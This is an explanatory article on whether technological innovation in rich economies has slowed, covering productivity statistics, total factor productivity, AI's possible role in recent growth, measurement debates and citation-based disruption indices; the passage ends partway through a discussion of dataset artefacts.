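# Is technological innovation slowing down?

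## The claim that innovation has slowed

Innovation is the invention of new products and methods together with their practical use. Even a brilliant invention can come to nothing. Leonardo da Vinci's 1485 drawing of a flying machine with flapping wings had essentially no effect on society. The heavy mouldboard plough was a much less exciting idea, but it fed a great many people by making the hard soils of northern Europe far more productive between the ninth and thirteenth centuries. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, use these two cases to explain why economists like to judge a technology by its use.

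Since about 2005, economists, investors and scientists have argued over the stagnation claim, the view that innovation in the richest economies has been slower since about 1970 than in the century before. Roberts (2011), who doubted the claim, complained in *The Great Stagnation?* that "stagnation" means standing still, whereas the word's best-known user, the economist Tyler Cowen, often concedes that American living standards kept rising after 1973 and that only the rate of growth fell. Roberts allowed that this milder thesis is easier to defend. It would still matter a great deal if true, because productivity growth is generally the biggest influence on long-run growth and living standards, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021), which advises the US Congress.

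People who claim that innovation has slowed mean different things by it. Some mean that important inventions have become rarer. Cowen leaned this way when he wrote, in a book passage quoted by Econlib (2011), that an average person could produce an important innovation more easily in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth. Worth's *Tyler Cowen Doesn’t Believe Tech Is Central Economic Driving Force* reports that in a 2011 debate, Cowen put the rate of new ideas at about one sixth of the rate in the 1920s and 1930s. But he offered that ratio as a productivity statistic, and productivity statistics measure the effect of ideas on output, not the number of ideas.

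Others think inventions keep coming but do less for ordinary life than electric light or the car did. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, takes this view in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (2018). Still others think laboratory research is still going well, but its results take longer to become products and to spread from firm to firm.

These versions need different evidence. A count of new drugs or patents can help show whether important inventions have become rarer, but it is hardly evidence of whether they change people's lives as much as they used to. The versions also imply different futures. If an invention is delayed, its benefits come later, but a house can get indoor plumbing for the first time only once.

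### Where the debate came from

Michael Mandel, then chief economist of *BusinessWeek*, argued in June 2009, during the financial crisis, that innovation had been delayed. In *Innovation Interrupted*, Mandel (2009) reviewed the breakthroughs that had filled the news in 1998, such as gene therapy and fuel-cell cars, and found that most had fallen far short commercially. His main example was Apligraf, a living skin substitute for wounds that would not heal. American regulators approved it in 1998, but it cost more to make than its maker, Organogenesis, could charge, and nobody knew how to ship living cells reliably. The company declared bankruptcy in 2002, but by 2009 it had lowered its costs and sales were growing by more than 20 percent a year.

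Mandel's wider evidence was weaker. A share index of large American drug, biotech and life-science companies fell 32 percent after inflation between the end of 1998 and the end of 2007, and a $30 billion US trade surplus in advanced technology products became a $53 billion deficit. He admitted that these were poor indicators. The trade figures, for instance, leave out services and whatever American companies make abroad. Share prices at the end of 1998 were also already partly inflated by the dot-com bubble, which makes them a bad baseline. His argument covered a single decade, while later writers who took up the theme dated the start of the slowdown to around 1970.

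Cowen brought the longer timescale to a wide public in January 2011. His grandmother, born in 1905, had seen the arrival of electricity, cars, flush toilets and antibiotics. In *Innovation Is Doing Little for Incomes*, Cowen (2011) wrote that he had seen nothing comparable since his own birth in 1962, even counting personal computers and smartphones. The same month he published *The Great Stagnation*, a $4 e-book of about 15,000 words. The Week reported that a *New York Times* columnist thought it might be the most debated nonfiction book of the year so far. Cowen argued in it that America had grown rich on the "low-hanging fruit" of free land, immigrant labor and powerful new technologies, and had by then used up most of it.

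Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist, summed up the claim in a slogan, "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", referring to the length limit of a post on Twitter. Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* identifies it as the opening of the manifesto of Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund. The manifesto, *What happened to the future?*, says that crossing the Atlantic was taking longer for the first time since the Industrial Revolution, and that putting a kilogram into orbit still cost about $19,000, hardly less than in the 1960s. It describes computing as the great exception. Thiel made the argument at length in "The End of the Future", which *National Review* published on October 3, 2011, according to The Stanford Review's *Is It the End of the Future*. In a collection of his statements compiled by Ngo and Nixon, he says that a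 great deal has been invented in computing, the world of "bits", but sees less progress in the world of "atoms", meaning energy, transport and medicine.

Gordon gave the debate its historical statistics. Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, pointed out that there was almost no growth before 1750 and questioned the assumption that growth will last forever, since many of the inventions behind it could happen only once. His 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, described those inventions sector by sector. Its reception was mixed. Soft Machines' *Institutions of innovation, ecologies of invention* found the evidence for a mid-century peak in growth watertight, but argued that Gordon had looked only at what consumers see and ignored the earlier inventions and research institutions behind it.

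By then the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve had accepted part of the argument and lowered their projections of productivity growth, as Cowen and Southwood recount. Scientists were also asking whether research was yielding less. Westlake (2015), in *What we talk about when we talk about stagnation*, doubted that the debate was worth having, because he thought it almost impossible to prove whether innovation is slowing. He suspected that the idea appealed to free-market writers because it shifted blame for the financial crisis from banks to technology, and to middle-aged men because they liked the machines of their youth. These suspicions about motive don't settle whether the claim is true, but much of the early debate did rely on anecdotes, such as Cowen's about his grandmother.

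### Output per hour, capital and TFP

In a passage quoted in Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel*, Thiel wrote that economic growth is easier to quantify than technical progress, so growth figures hold indirect clues about progress. Cowen and Thiel both relied on the income of the typical American. Median family income roughly doubled between 1947 and 1977, then grew by less than 25 percent in the next thirty years. Yet output per person roughly doubled in both periods, according to CBS News' *Is the Internet Economy Destroying Our Standard of Living*. A good part of the slowdown in median income growth must therefore reflect who received the gains, which is a separate question from how fast technology improved.

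Output per person can mislead in the other direction. Women moved into paid work in large numbers between 1965 and 1990, and as Gordon observes, this raised output per person because the average person worked more hours for pay. Labor productivity, which is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked, avoids both problems. Optimists and pessimists both accept it as a test of their claims. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a formal bet between the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Gordon. Brynjolfsson bet that labor productivity in American private business outside farming will grow by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from 2020 through 2029.

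Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, software and buildings to work with. A builder with an excavator, for example, moves more earth than one with a shovel. Economists call growth in this capital per hour worked capital deepening. Output per hour can also rise because someone has found a better method, so the economy produces more from the same labor and capital. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures this as output per combined unit of labor and capital, and its growth is the usual proxy for technical progress.

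The economist Robert Solow showed in 1957 how to separate the two. He treated output as a function of capital and labor, multiplied by a term for the state of technology. The growth of output then breaks up as follows:

growth of output = growth of TFP + *a* × growth of capital + (1 − *a*) × growth of hours

Here *a* is capital's share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. Two assumptions justify using income shares as weights, as the handbook chapter Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* explains. Competition is perfect, so that each input earns what it adds to output, and doubling all inputs exactly doubles output, so that the shares add up to one. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives the growth-accounting equation:

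growth of labor productivity = growth of TFP + *a* × growth of capital per hour

Suppose capital's share is one third, capital per hour grows by 3 percent a year, and labor productivity grows by 2 percent. Capital deepening contributes one third of 3, or 1 percentage point, and the remaining 1 percent is TFP growth. If capital per hour had instead grown by 6 percent, capital deepening would account for all 2 percent of labor productivity growth, and TFP growth would be zero. Output per hour grows at the same rate in both cases, but only in the first does the calculation show anything like technical progress.

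Real figures need one more term, for the skill and experience of the workforce, because an hour of work by an experienced engineer counts for more than an hour by a trainee. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that labor productivity in American private business outside farming rose by 2.2 percent in 2025. TFP rose by 0.8 percent, according to the Bureau's *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). Capital deepening contributed about 0.9 points, based on the index in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). That leaves about half a point for changes in skill and experience.

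TFP is a residual, the output growth left over after statisticians subtract the contribution of the inputs they can measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity Release Technical Notes* explain that this residual includes economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms as well as technology. TFP also swings with the business cycle. A factory that keeps its staff on through a recession records the same machines and hours but produces less, so its TFP falls even though its technology hasn't changed. Utilization-adjusted TFP removes the effect of using workers and machines more or less intensively than usual. TFP growth also cannot be fully separated from capital deepening, since firms often buy new machines because better ones have been invented.

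Labor productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) can grow at different rates for years. Since 2022, American labor productivity has grown faster than utilization-adjusted TFP as spending on data centers and other equipment for artificial intelligence has surged, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026). A similar gap opened in the mid-1990s, shortly before a productivity boom, so the current one is hard to interpret.

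### What a lower growth rate does

Small differences in these percentages add up. At a steady growth rate, output per hour doubles in roughly 70 years divided by the rate in percent, which is 35 years at 2 percent a year and 70 years at 1 percent. After 70 years, output per hour is four times its starting level at 2 percent growth and twice its starting level at 1 percent.

In 2012 the American economy produced $53.90 for each hour of work, in 2005 prices. Gordon calculated that the figure would have been $83.20, about 54 percent more, if output per hour had kept to its 1948–72 trend. He estimated that American income per person doubled in the 28 years from 1929 and again in the 31 years from 1957, but that the next doubling after 2007 might take about a century. The last estimate is a forecast, and Gordon himself called the curve behind it a fantasy.

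Even so, his forecast has Americans in 2100 almost twice as rich as in 2007. Living standards can keep rising indefinitely while their growth rate falls. One of Thiel's own examples of a slowdown looks much smaller in amounts than in percentages. He wrote in 2011 that grain yields rose by 126 percent between 1950 and 1980 but by only 47 percent in the three decades since. If the 1950 yield is set at 100, the yield was 226 in 1980 and about 332 in 2011. The percentage gain fell by more than half, but the grain added per acre fell by only about a sixth.

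The claim is also compatible with fast growth in poorer countries, which can grow quickly by adopting what others have already invented. Cowen and Southwood point out that world output went from well below $10 trillion in 1965 to over $80 trillion by the late 2010s. The stagnation claim concerns the most technologically advanced countries, which have no one ahead of them to copy.

### General-purpose technologies

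Many accounts of the slowdown depend on the idea that a few technologies matter far more than the rest. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described these general-purpose technologies in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), using the steam engine and the electric motor as historical cases. Such a technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. For example, a better electric motor makes it worthwhile to design a better washing machine.

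The large gains from such technologies come late. Factories that swapped steam engines for electric motors became only a little more efficient at first, and the large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their floor plans around electric power, according to *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an *Economist* article reprinted in The Nightly. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, which Fortune (2026) describes as heavy investment with early gains that are hard to see, followed by a takeoff. The gains also shrink eventually. Once nearly every American home had electricity, the next improvement in lighting was bound to matter less.

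A period of slow growth may be the tail end of an old technology or the run-up to a new one, and the two are hard to tell apart at the time. Jovanovic and Rousseau judged the eras of electrification and information technology similar, and had earlier predicted that growth would be faster in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s. Growth has so far fallen short of that prediction. Other historians doubt that a few big technologies explain much. Cowen and Southwood cite watchmaking and the sturdiness of ships, which improved a great deal during the Industrial Revolution without any help from coal. On this view, what changed was a general habit of tinkering.

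### The rival explanations

One explanation is that growth has slowed less than it seems, because official statistics miss much of the value of new goods. Gordon thinks that growth fell after 1970 because the "great inventions", his name for the late-nineteenth-century clusters around things like electricity and the internal combustion engine, had by then produced most of their gains. Another explanation is that technology ultimately depends on fundamental discoveries, especially in physics, and that the most useful of these have already been made. The science writer John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that human knowledge may have limits, and he returned to this thesis in a Flux interview, *Science was always threatened by human limits* (2026). Alternatively, new ideas may remain but take more and more research to find, partly because each generation must learn more before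 it can add anything.

Some dispute the claim that innovation has slowed, arguing that new technologies are made by combining existing ones, so small advances can accumulate into large ones. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) makes this argument in reply to Thiel. Thiel puts much of the blame on regulation, which he thinks has made it slow and expensive to build new things in the physical world. If the problem is the cost of research, artificial intelligence might reduce it by doing much of the work of researchers.

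## What the productivity record shows, and what it may miss

According to Gordon's *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016), a magazine summary of his book, American output per hour grew by 2.82 percent a year between 1920 and 1970, more than a percentage point faster than between 1890 and 1920 or between 1970 and 2014. These figures support only part of the stagnation claim, because growth after 1970 was slower than in the previous half century but about as fast as it had been around 1900. Education and capital deepening contributed roughly the same amount in all three periods, so Gordon attributes the whole difference to total factor productivity.

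Labor productivity and TFP grew slowly after 1970, sped up between 1994 and 2004 as offices replaced typewriters and filing cabinets with networked computers, and then slowed again. *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) gives Gordon's TFP figures for each period. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) gives official labor productivity figures up to the third quarter of 2026. For TFP in the most recent years, *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) uses estimates by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

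| Period | Labor productivity, % a year | TFP, % a year | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–70 | 2.82 | 1.89 | Gordon; MIT Technology Review |
| 1970–94 | 1.38 (an average that also takes in 2004–15) | 0.57 | Gordon; MIT Technology Review |
| 1994–2004 | 2.26 | 1.03 | Gordon; MIT Technology Review |
| 2004–19 | 1.5 (late 2007 to late 2019) | 0.4 (2004–14) | Bureau of Labor Statistics; MIT Technology Review |
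| Since 2019 | 2.3 (to the third quarter of 2026) | 0.7 (early 2023 to mid-2026) | Bureau of Labor Statistics; Li |

Gordon's labor figures cover the whole economy, including government, whose output statisticians value largely at what it costs to produce. The Bureau's figures cover private business outside farming, where measured productivity usually grows faster. According to that 2017 review, *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* puts business-sector productivity growth at 3.2 percent a year for 1995–2004, almost a percentage point above Gordon's figure for nearly the same decade. So the Bureau's 2.3 percent since 2019 cannot be compared directly with Gordon's 2.82 percent for 1920–70.

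Li's numbers use one definition throughout, so they are a safer guide to the recent past. Output per hour in the business sector grew 3.3 percent a year from 1996 to 2004, 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022, and 2.5 percent from early 2023 to mid-2026. Utilization-adjusted TFP grew 2 percent, 0.5 percent and 0.7 percent a year over the same periods. Labor productivity growth has recovered more than half of what it lost after 2004, and TFP growth about an eighth.

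Fernald (2014) showed in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* that productivity growth slowed several years before the crisis. The Great Recession therefore did not cause the slowdown after 2004. The slowdown was greatest in industries that made information technology or used a lot of it, and Fernald interpreted it as a return to normal after nearly a decade of exceptional gains from computers. According to the 2017 review, 60 to 65 percent of the fall in business-sector labor productivity growth came from TFP.

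Gordon documents slower productivity growth in Western Europe and the developed economies of East Asia as well as in the United States, so an explanation that applies only to America is unlikely to be enough. The pickup of the last few years is more concentrated in the United States. Quartz reports that US labor productivity has lately grown faster than that of the advanced European economies.

### The pickup since 2019

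American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures can be revised substantially, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had first put this one at 3.6 percent. Averages over a business cycle are steadier. Labor productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the last quarter of 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous cycle and close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947. Manufacturing contributed little to this growth. Its productivity has risen by only 0.3 percent a year since 2019 and fell by 0.1 percent in the latest year.

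TFP has behaved quite differently. It rose by 1.1 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but utilization-adjusted TFP fell by 0.42 percent, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*. Output per hour can grow while the best available proxy for technology shrinks, because technology is only one of the things that raise it:

growth of labor productivity = growth of utilization-adjusted TFP + change in utilization + capital deepening + change in the quality of labor

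Labor productivity growth averaged about 2.0 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026. Higher utilization added 1.5 points, and more capital per hour and a more skilled or experienced workforce together added 0.9, while a fall in adjusted TFP subtracted 0.4. That fall covers only one year, whereas the 2.3 percent figure covers nearly seven.

Capital deepening can continue as long as firms keep investing, but utilization is limited by the hours in a day and by how hard staff can work. If higher utilization explains most of the latest year's growth, that growth will fade unless another source replaces it.

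The fall in adjusted TFP doesn't mean that American technology got worse. Nobody observes effort directly, so the San Francisco Fed infers it using changes in hours per worker, and its quarterly estimates vary widely. Adjusted TFP grew at an annual rate of 2.35 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and shrank at a rate of 2.19 percent in the second quarter of 2026, but technology does not improve and decline that quickly. Li's longer window is more reliable and shows the same pattern, though less strongly. Since early 2023, capital investment and utilization together have added 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, nearly double their contribution in 2005–22.

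Economists at the San Francisco Fed have also estimated the probability that the economy has entered a new period of fast growth. Their model treats the past seventy years as alternating between sustained periods of high and low growth, with quarterly noise on top. For the end of 2025, the probability of being in a high-growth period was 57 percent using labor productivity and 21 percent using adjusted TFP. The second figure has probably dropped since, because adjusted TFP then fell for two quarters at annual rates of more than 2 percent.

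A low probability would not have ruled out a boom in the 1990s. When the same economists ran the model on data ending in 1997, with the boom already under way, both probabilities were rising but uncertain, and labor productivity gave the more optimistic reading, as it does now. This test makes the model look better than it would have at the time, because it used revised figures that nobody had in 1997. An early boom and a temporary blip can also look alike in such a model, so the resemblance to the 1990s is only mildly encouraging.

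### Surplus workers or artificial intelligence

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thinks much of the pickup is a routine adjustment in the labor market. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected a rebound in demand, which was slow to arrive. In his view, they have been working off the surplus since 2022. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck calculates that labor input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–19, while output growth barely changed. In the boom of 1995–2000, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3 percent a year to about 5 percent.

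Luck then compared industries and found that hours later slowed the most in those that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021. He also tested six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, one of them built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries cut back on hours or which became more productive.

This is good evidence about the start of the pickup, but weaker evidence about its present state. The industry productivity figures stop in 2024, before the largest AI investments. A surplus of workers from 2021 should also run out at some point, and five years is a long time for one to last. Luck's other observation, that growth in capital slowed too, is weaker than it looks, because capital per hour can still grow faster if growth in hours slows by more than growth in capital.

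The question matters for public finances. The Congressional Budget Office first included an assumption about AI in its productivity forecast in February 2026. Luck estimates that if the part of the productivity pickup that comes from slower growth in hours worked fully reverses, the federal government will have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years than it expects.

Other researchers have also looked for AI by asking whether the industries that use it most have sped up most. The answers lean the same way, though less firmly:

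- Staff at the Federal Reserve Board sorted industries into high, medium and low exposure. Output per hour appears to grow faster in the highly exposed group, which includes finance and information, but Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, found that the trends in all three groups had been fairly consistent over time.
- At the Kansas City Fed, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found faster growth in industries that had adopted more AI. But adoption explained little of the change in what each industry contributed to the total, and a few industries accounted for most of the gains.
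- Li found that professional services contributed more to growth than before the pandemic, while information, finance and education, which also use a lot of AI, did not.

Chad Syverson, a productivity economist at the University of Chicago, got a slightly more hopeful result in an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group. Sectors that had adopted more AI by 2025 also showed a larger rise in their contribution to productivity growth, but the link was too weak to rule out chance. Much of the weakness came from retail, whose contribution rose a great deal with little AI adoption. Without retail the correlation more than doubled, though Syverson calls dropping an awkward observation "thin statistical ice".

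He also thinks the timing is evidence against AI as the sole original cause. Productivity growth rose from about 1.5 percent a year to 2.2 percent starting in mid-2022, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. Around then, workers were changing jobs and people were starting businesses at unusually high rates, which could have moved labor to better uses. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, another paper by Federal Reserve Board staff. They judge that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far and that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think AI will likely have large and lasting effects, and they expect most of the transition to lie ahead.

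Controlled studies of individual workers do find large gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist on the optimistic side of the bet with Gordon, found that AI assistance raised the productivity of customer service agents by as much as 34 percent. But Soto and colleagues argue that if a programmer writes code faster and the firm still waits on testing or approval, the firm's output hardly changes. Comparisons between industries can also miss gains, because a bank's AI may help its customers in construction or retail more than it raises the bank's own measured output.

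### The bet

Brynjolfsson and Gordon have a $400 bet on productivity growth, which Brynjolfsson wins if it averages more than 1.8 percent a year through the end of 2029. He told Marketplace, in *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, that it is more of a reputational bet. Gordon expects AI to raise productivity, but he doesn't think it will transform the economy as electricity and computers did.

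Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Ten years at 1.8 percent add up to 18 points of growth, ignoring compounding, which hardly changes the result. Growth of 2.3 percent a year over the first six and three-quarter years comes to about 15.5 points. That leaves 2.5 points for the last three and a quarter years, so Gordon wins only if growth averages less than about 0.8 percent a year from here on. Rounding in the 2.3 percent figure could move that threshold by about a tenth of a point.

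Growth that slow would be about half the 1.5 percent rate of the cycle that ended in 2019. If productivity growth returned to 1.5 percent, the decade would average about 2.0 percent and Brynjolfsson would win the bet. A slump deep enough for him to lose is possible, though. Gordon calculated that productivity in the whole economy grew by only 0.5 percent a year in the six years ending in 2015.

But the bet is a poor test of the stagnation claim. Labor productivity can rise through capital deepening and higher utilization, so Brynjolfsson could win with TFP growth close to zero. He could also win because of a burst of new businesses in 2021 and 2022 that had nothing to do with AI.

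### What the statistics leave out

Official statistics may miss much of the benefit of free web searches and of phones that improve without a rise in price. But this error can explain the slowdown only if it has grown. If statisticians had always missed half a point of growth a year, true growth would have been half a point higher than measured both before and after 2004, and the slowdown would be the same size. The missed growth must also be large enough to account for the lost output. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) calculated that American GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019, or nearly $13,000 per American, if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace.

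Free digital goods are the most popular candidate for what the productivity record may miss. GDP counts what people pay, and the advertising that funds a search engine counts as a cost of selling other products. In online experiments that Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published in 2019, the median participant wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. If that figure is taken at face value, search engines alone could account for the gap.

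The $17,500 figure for search engines shouldn't be taken at face value. It is mostly consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, and GDP leaves this out for every product. If we add it for search engines, we also have to add it for clean water and antibiotics, which would raise estimates of growth before 1970. A good part of the gain also came before the slowdown, since Google started in 1998 and Wikipedia in 2001, although smartphones came after it.

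Syverson tested the mismeasurement explanation in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). If uncounted digital benefits caused the slowdown, it should have been worse in countries that produce or use more information technology, but he found no such relationship across dozens of countries. He estimated the output missing by 2015 at $2.7 trillion or more, far above published estimates of the consumer surplus from internet technologies. For even a modest part of that missing output to have come from the industries that make and supply digital technology, they must have grown several times as fast as measured, which is hard to believe.

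His last test compared two measures of the economy's output in the national accounts, total spending and total income. If companies were paying workers to make products and then giving the products away, income would exceed spending. Income did exceed spending on average after 2004, but the gap had begun to open before productivity slowed. It also came from unusually high profits, when it would have come from high wages if the explanation were right.

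Quality change is harder for statisticians to handle. If people spend the same amount on laptops as last year but each laptop is a tenth better, real output has risen by about a tenth. If the price index misses the improvement, measured output will not grow. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf agreed that official figures understate improvements in computers and similar hardware, and that for some equipment the error had grown. But America was making less of this equipment at home. When a computer is imported, understating its quality understates investment and imports by the same amount, so the two errors cancel in GDP. The error therefore reduced measured growth more in 1995–2004 than afterwards, and correcting it makes the slowdown in labor productivity larger.

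Byrne and his coauthors considered smartphones and social media separately. These help people do more with their free time, which raises their well-being without making businesses more productive. Even counted in full, the gains were too small to make up for the losses from slower growth in the market economy. Fernald made the same point to MIT Technology Review in 2016, saying that "the [productivity] slowdown is real".

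Another source of error arises when a product disappears from the shops. Statisticians then often assume that its price would have changed at the same rate as the prices of similar products still on sale. That works badly if a better or cheaper rival drove it out. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud, Timo Boppart, Peter Klenow and Huiyu Li, the economist behind the San Francisco Fed figures, estimated how much growth goes missing this way in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019). They could not observe the quality of new products, so they used market shares. If newcomers offer better value than the price index allows for, customers will switch to them and the survivors will lose ground:

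missing growth = yearly percentage fall in the survivors' market share ÷ (σ − 1)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how readily customers switch when one product becomes better value than another. If σ is 4 and the survivors' market share shrinks by 1.5 percent a year, statisticians miss 0.5 percentage points of growth a year. With a higher σ, the same shift in market share implies less missing growth, because a smaller advantage is enough to win customers.

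Aghion and his coauthors applied this to American businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013, using the opening and closing of stores, hotels and factories as a stand-in for new and vanishing products. They found about half a percentage point of missing growth a year, more of it in hotels and restaurants than in manufacturing. That is comparable to Gordon's figure for TFP growth in 1970–94. But the missing growth did not increase much after 2005, so it can't explain why measured growth fell so sharply then.

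Gordon thinks that measurement errors have the opposite effect over the long term, hiding how much growth has fallen since 1970. Infant mortality dropped from 22 percent in 1890 to less than 1 percent after 1950, but real GDP leaves out the value of the lives saved. The consumer price index did not cover cars until 1936, so it missed their early improvement, whereas after the Second World War statisticians adjusted carefully for the quality of new models. Gordon may well be right, but his comparison rests partly on judgment because nobody has measured the uncounted gains of both eras on the same scale.

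Statisticians have caught up with technology before. In the late 1980s economists puzzled over why computers had done so little for productivity. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, researchers with better data and methods later showed that information technology had contributed a great deal to American growth. But the slowdown of 1970–94 remained in the improved figures.

### The productivity J-curve

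Syverson rejects free digital goods as an explanation, but he takes another kind of mismeasurement seriously. With Brynjolfsson and the economist Daniel Rock, he developed the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first understates and later overstates the effect of a new general-purpose technology.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who make 100 units of output a year, and it assigns ten of them to redesign its processes around AI. Output falls to 90 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. If the ten had built an office block instead, statisticians would have counted it as investment and therefore as output. Better processes are also an investment, but standard accounts mostly leave them out.

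Later the ten go back to ordinary work, and with the new processes the company makes 115 units. Part of that gain is a return on the earlier investment, just as rent is a return on a building. Statisticians have no record of the investment, so they don't subtract its contribution, and the whole gain counts as productivity growth.

For earlier technologies, Syverson and his coauthors found that the understatement could last well over a decade and that the accumulated error could reach 10 percent or more. A 10 percent error built up over fifteen years would lower measured growth by roughly 0.6 points a year. That would explain about a third of the 1.9-point fall in business-sector labor productivity growth after 2004.

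The J-curve does less well at explaining the whole period since 1970. Uncounted investment lowers measured growth only while it is increasing relative to output, and afterwards measured growth should be too high. The dip can plausibly fit computers before 1994, and the recovery the following decade. But explaining the slowdown after 2004 requires another technology with heavy hidden investment, and spending on AI was small for most of those years. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, nevertheless judged such delays the most likely main reason why impressive technology and poor statistics had coexisted.

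Brynjolfsson believes the upward part of the curve has now begun. He pointed to a revision in early 2026 that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, Fortune reports. Because there were fewer workers than previously thought, each was producing more. He wrote that the United States was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". Rock suspects that machine learning from the 2010s is the AI now affecting the figures, and that generative AI is too new to matter yet, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*.

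Weak hiring with steady output is also what Luck expects from firms that are working off surplus workers. And adjusted TFP, which should rise strongly in the harvest phase of a J-curve, fell over the year to mid-2026. These figures could mean that companies are still reorganizing around generative AI and the J-curve's dip is deepening, but the same figures would appear if AI had done little. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, looked for signs of AI in the profit margins of large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms and found none. In February 2026 he wrote that AI might or might not be following a J-curve.

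## Whether papers and patents break less new ground

Productivity statistics reflect an idea only after businesses use it, often decades later, and they don't separate its effect from everything else that raises output. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure invention directly, using the references that papers and patents make to earlier work. If a new paper changes a field, later researchers should cite it and stop citing the older work it replaced.

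The best-known measure built on this idea is the disruption index, also called the CD index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed in 2017. Take one paper and call the works in its reference list its predecessors. Then count the later works that cite the paper, its predecessors, or both:

disruption index = (works citing only the paper − works citing the paper and its predecessors) ÷ (works citing only the paper + works citing both + works citing only the predecessors)

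Suppose six later works cite only the paper, two cite it together with a predecessor, and two cite only predecessors. The index is (6 − 2) ÷ (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4. It would be 1, the highest possible score, if all ten works cited only the paper, and −1, the lowest, if all ten cited both the paper and a predecessor. Researchers call high-scoring work disruptive and low-scoring work consolidating.

Works that cite only the predecessors can easily dominate the score. If the example had 32 of them instead of two, the score would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, even though the works citing the paper were unchanged. Some researchers leave this count out for that reason, according to *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026).

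*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) applied the index to 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010, counting citations over the five years after publication (University of Minnesota, *Science and technology are becoming less disruptive*). The average score fell by about 90 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010 and 80 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010, according to Sobkowicz's *Below the Surface* (2026). The result made headlines around the world and was mentioned in congressional hearings and White House speeches.

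The number of highly disruptive papers and patents in the study stayed roughly constant, however, as Science Media Centre Spain (2023) noted. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in a later analysis of 41 million papers. The share of papers scoring above zero for disruption fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers held steady.

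Sobkowicz cites an estimate that the number of scientific papers has grown by about 5 percent a year since 1945, which would make the yearly total about 24 times larger by 2010. If the number of highly disruptive papers stayed the same, their share of all papers fell by about 96 percent. The average score would then fall by about as much, provided ordinary papers score close to zero, even though science was producing as many breakthroughs a year as before. The falling average score therefore suggests that breakthroughs haven't kept up with the growth in research, which is evidence that each one now takes more research, but it doesn't show that there are fewer breakthroughs each year.

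### Missing references

Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that most of the decline came from faulty records. A bug in the plotting software had dropped the highest scores from two of the 2023 study's charts. When Holst and colleagues redrew the charts, 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents appeared with a score of exactly 1.

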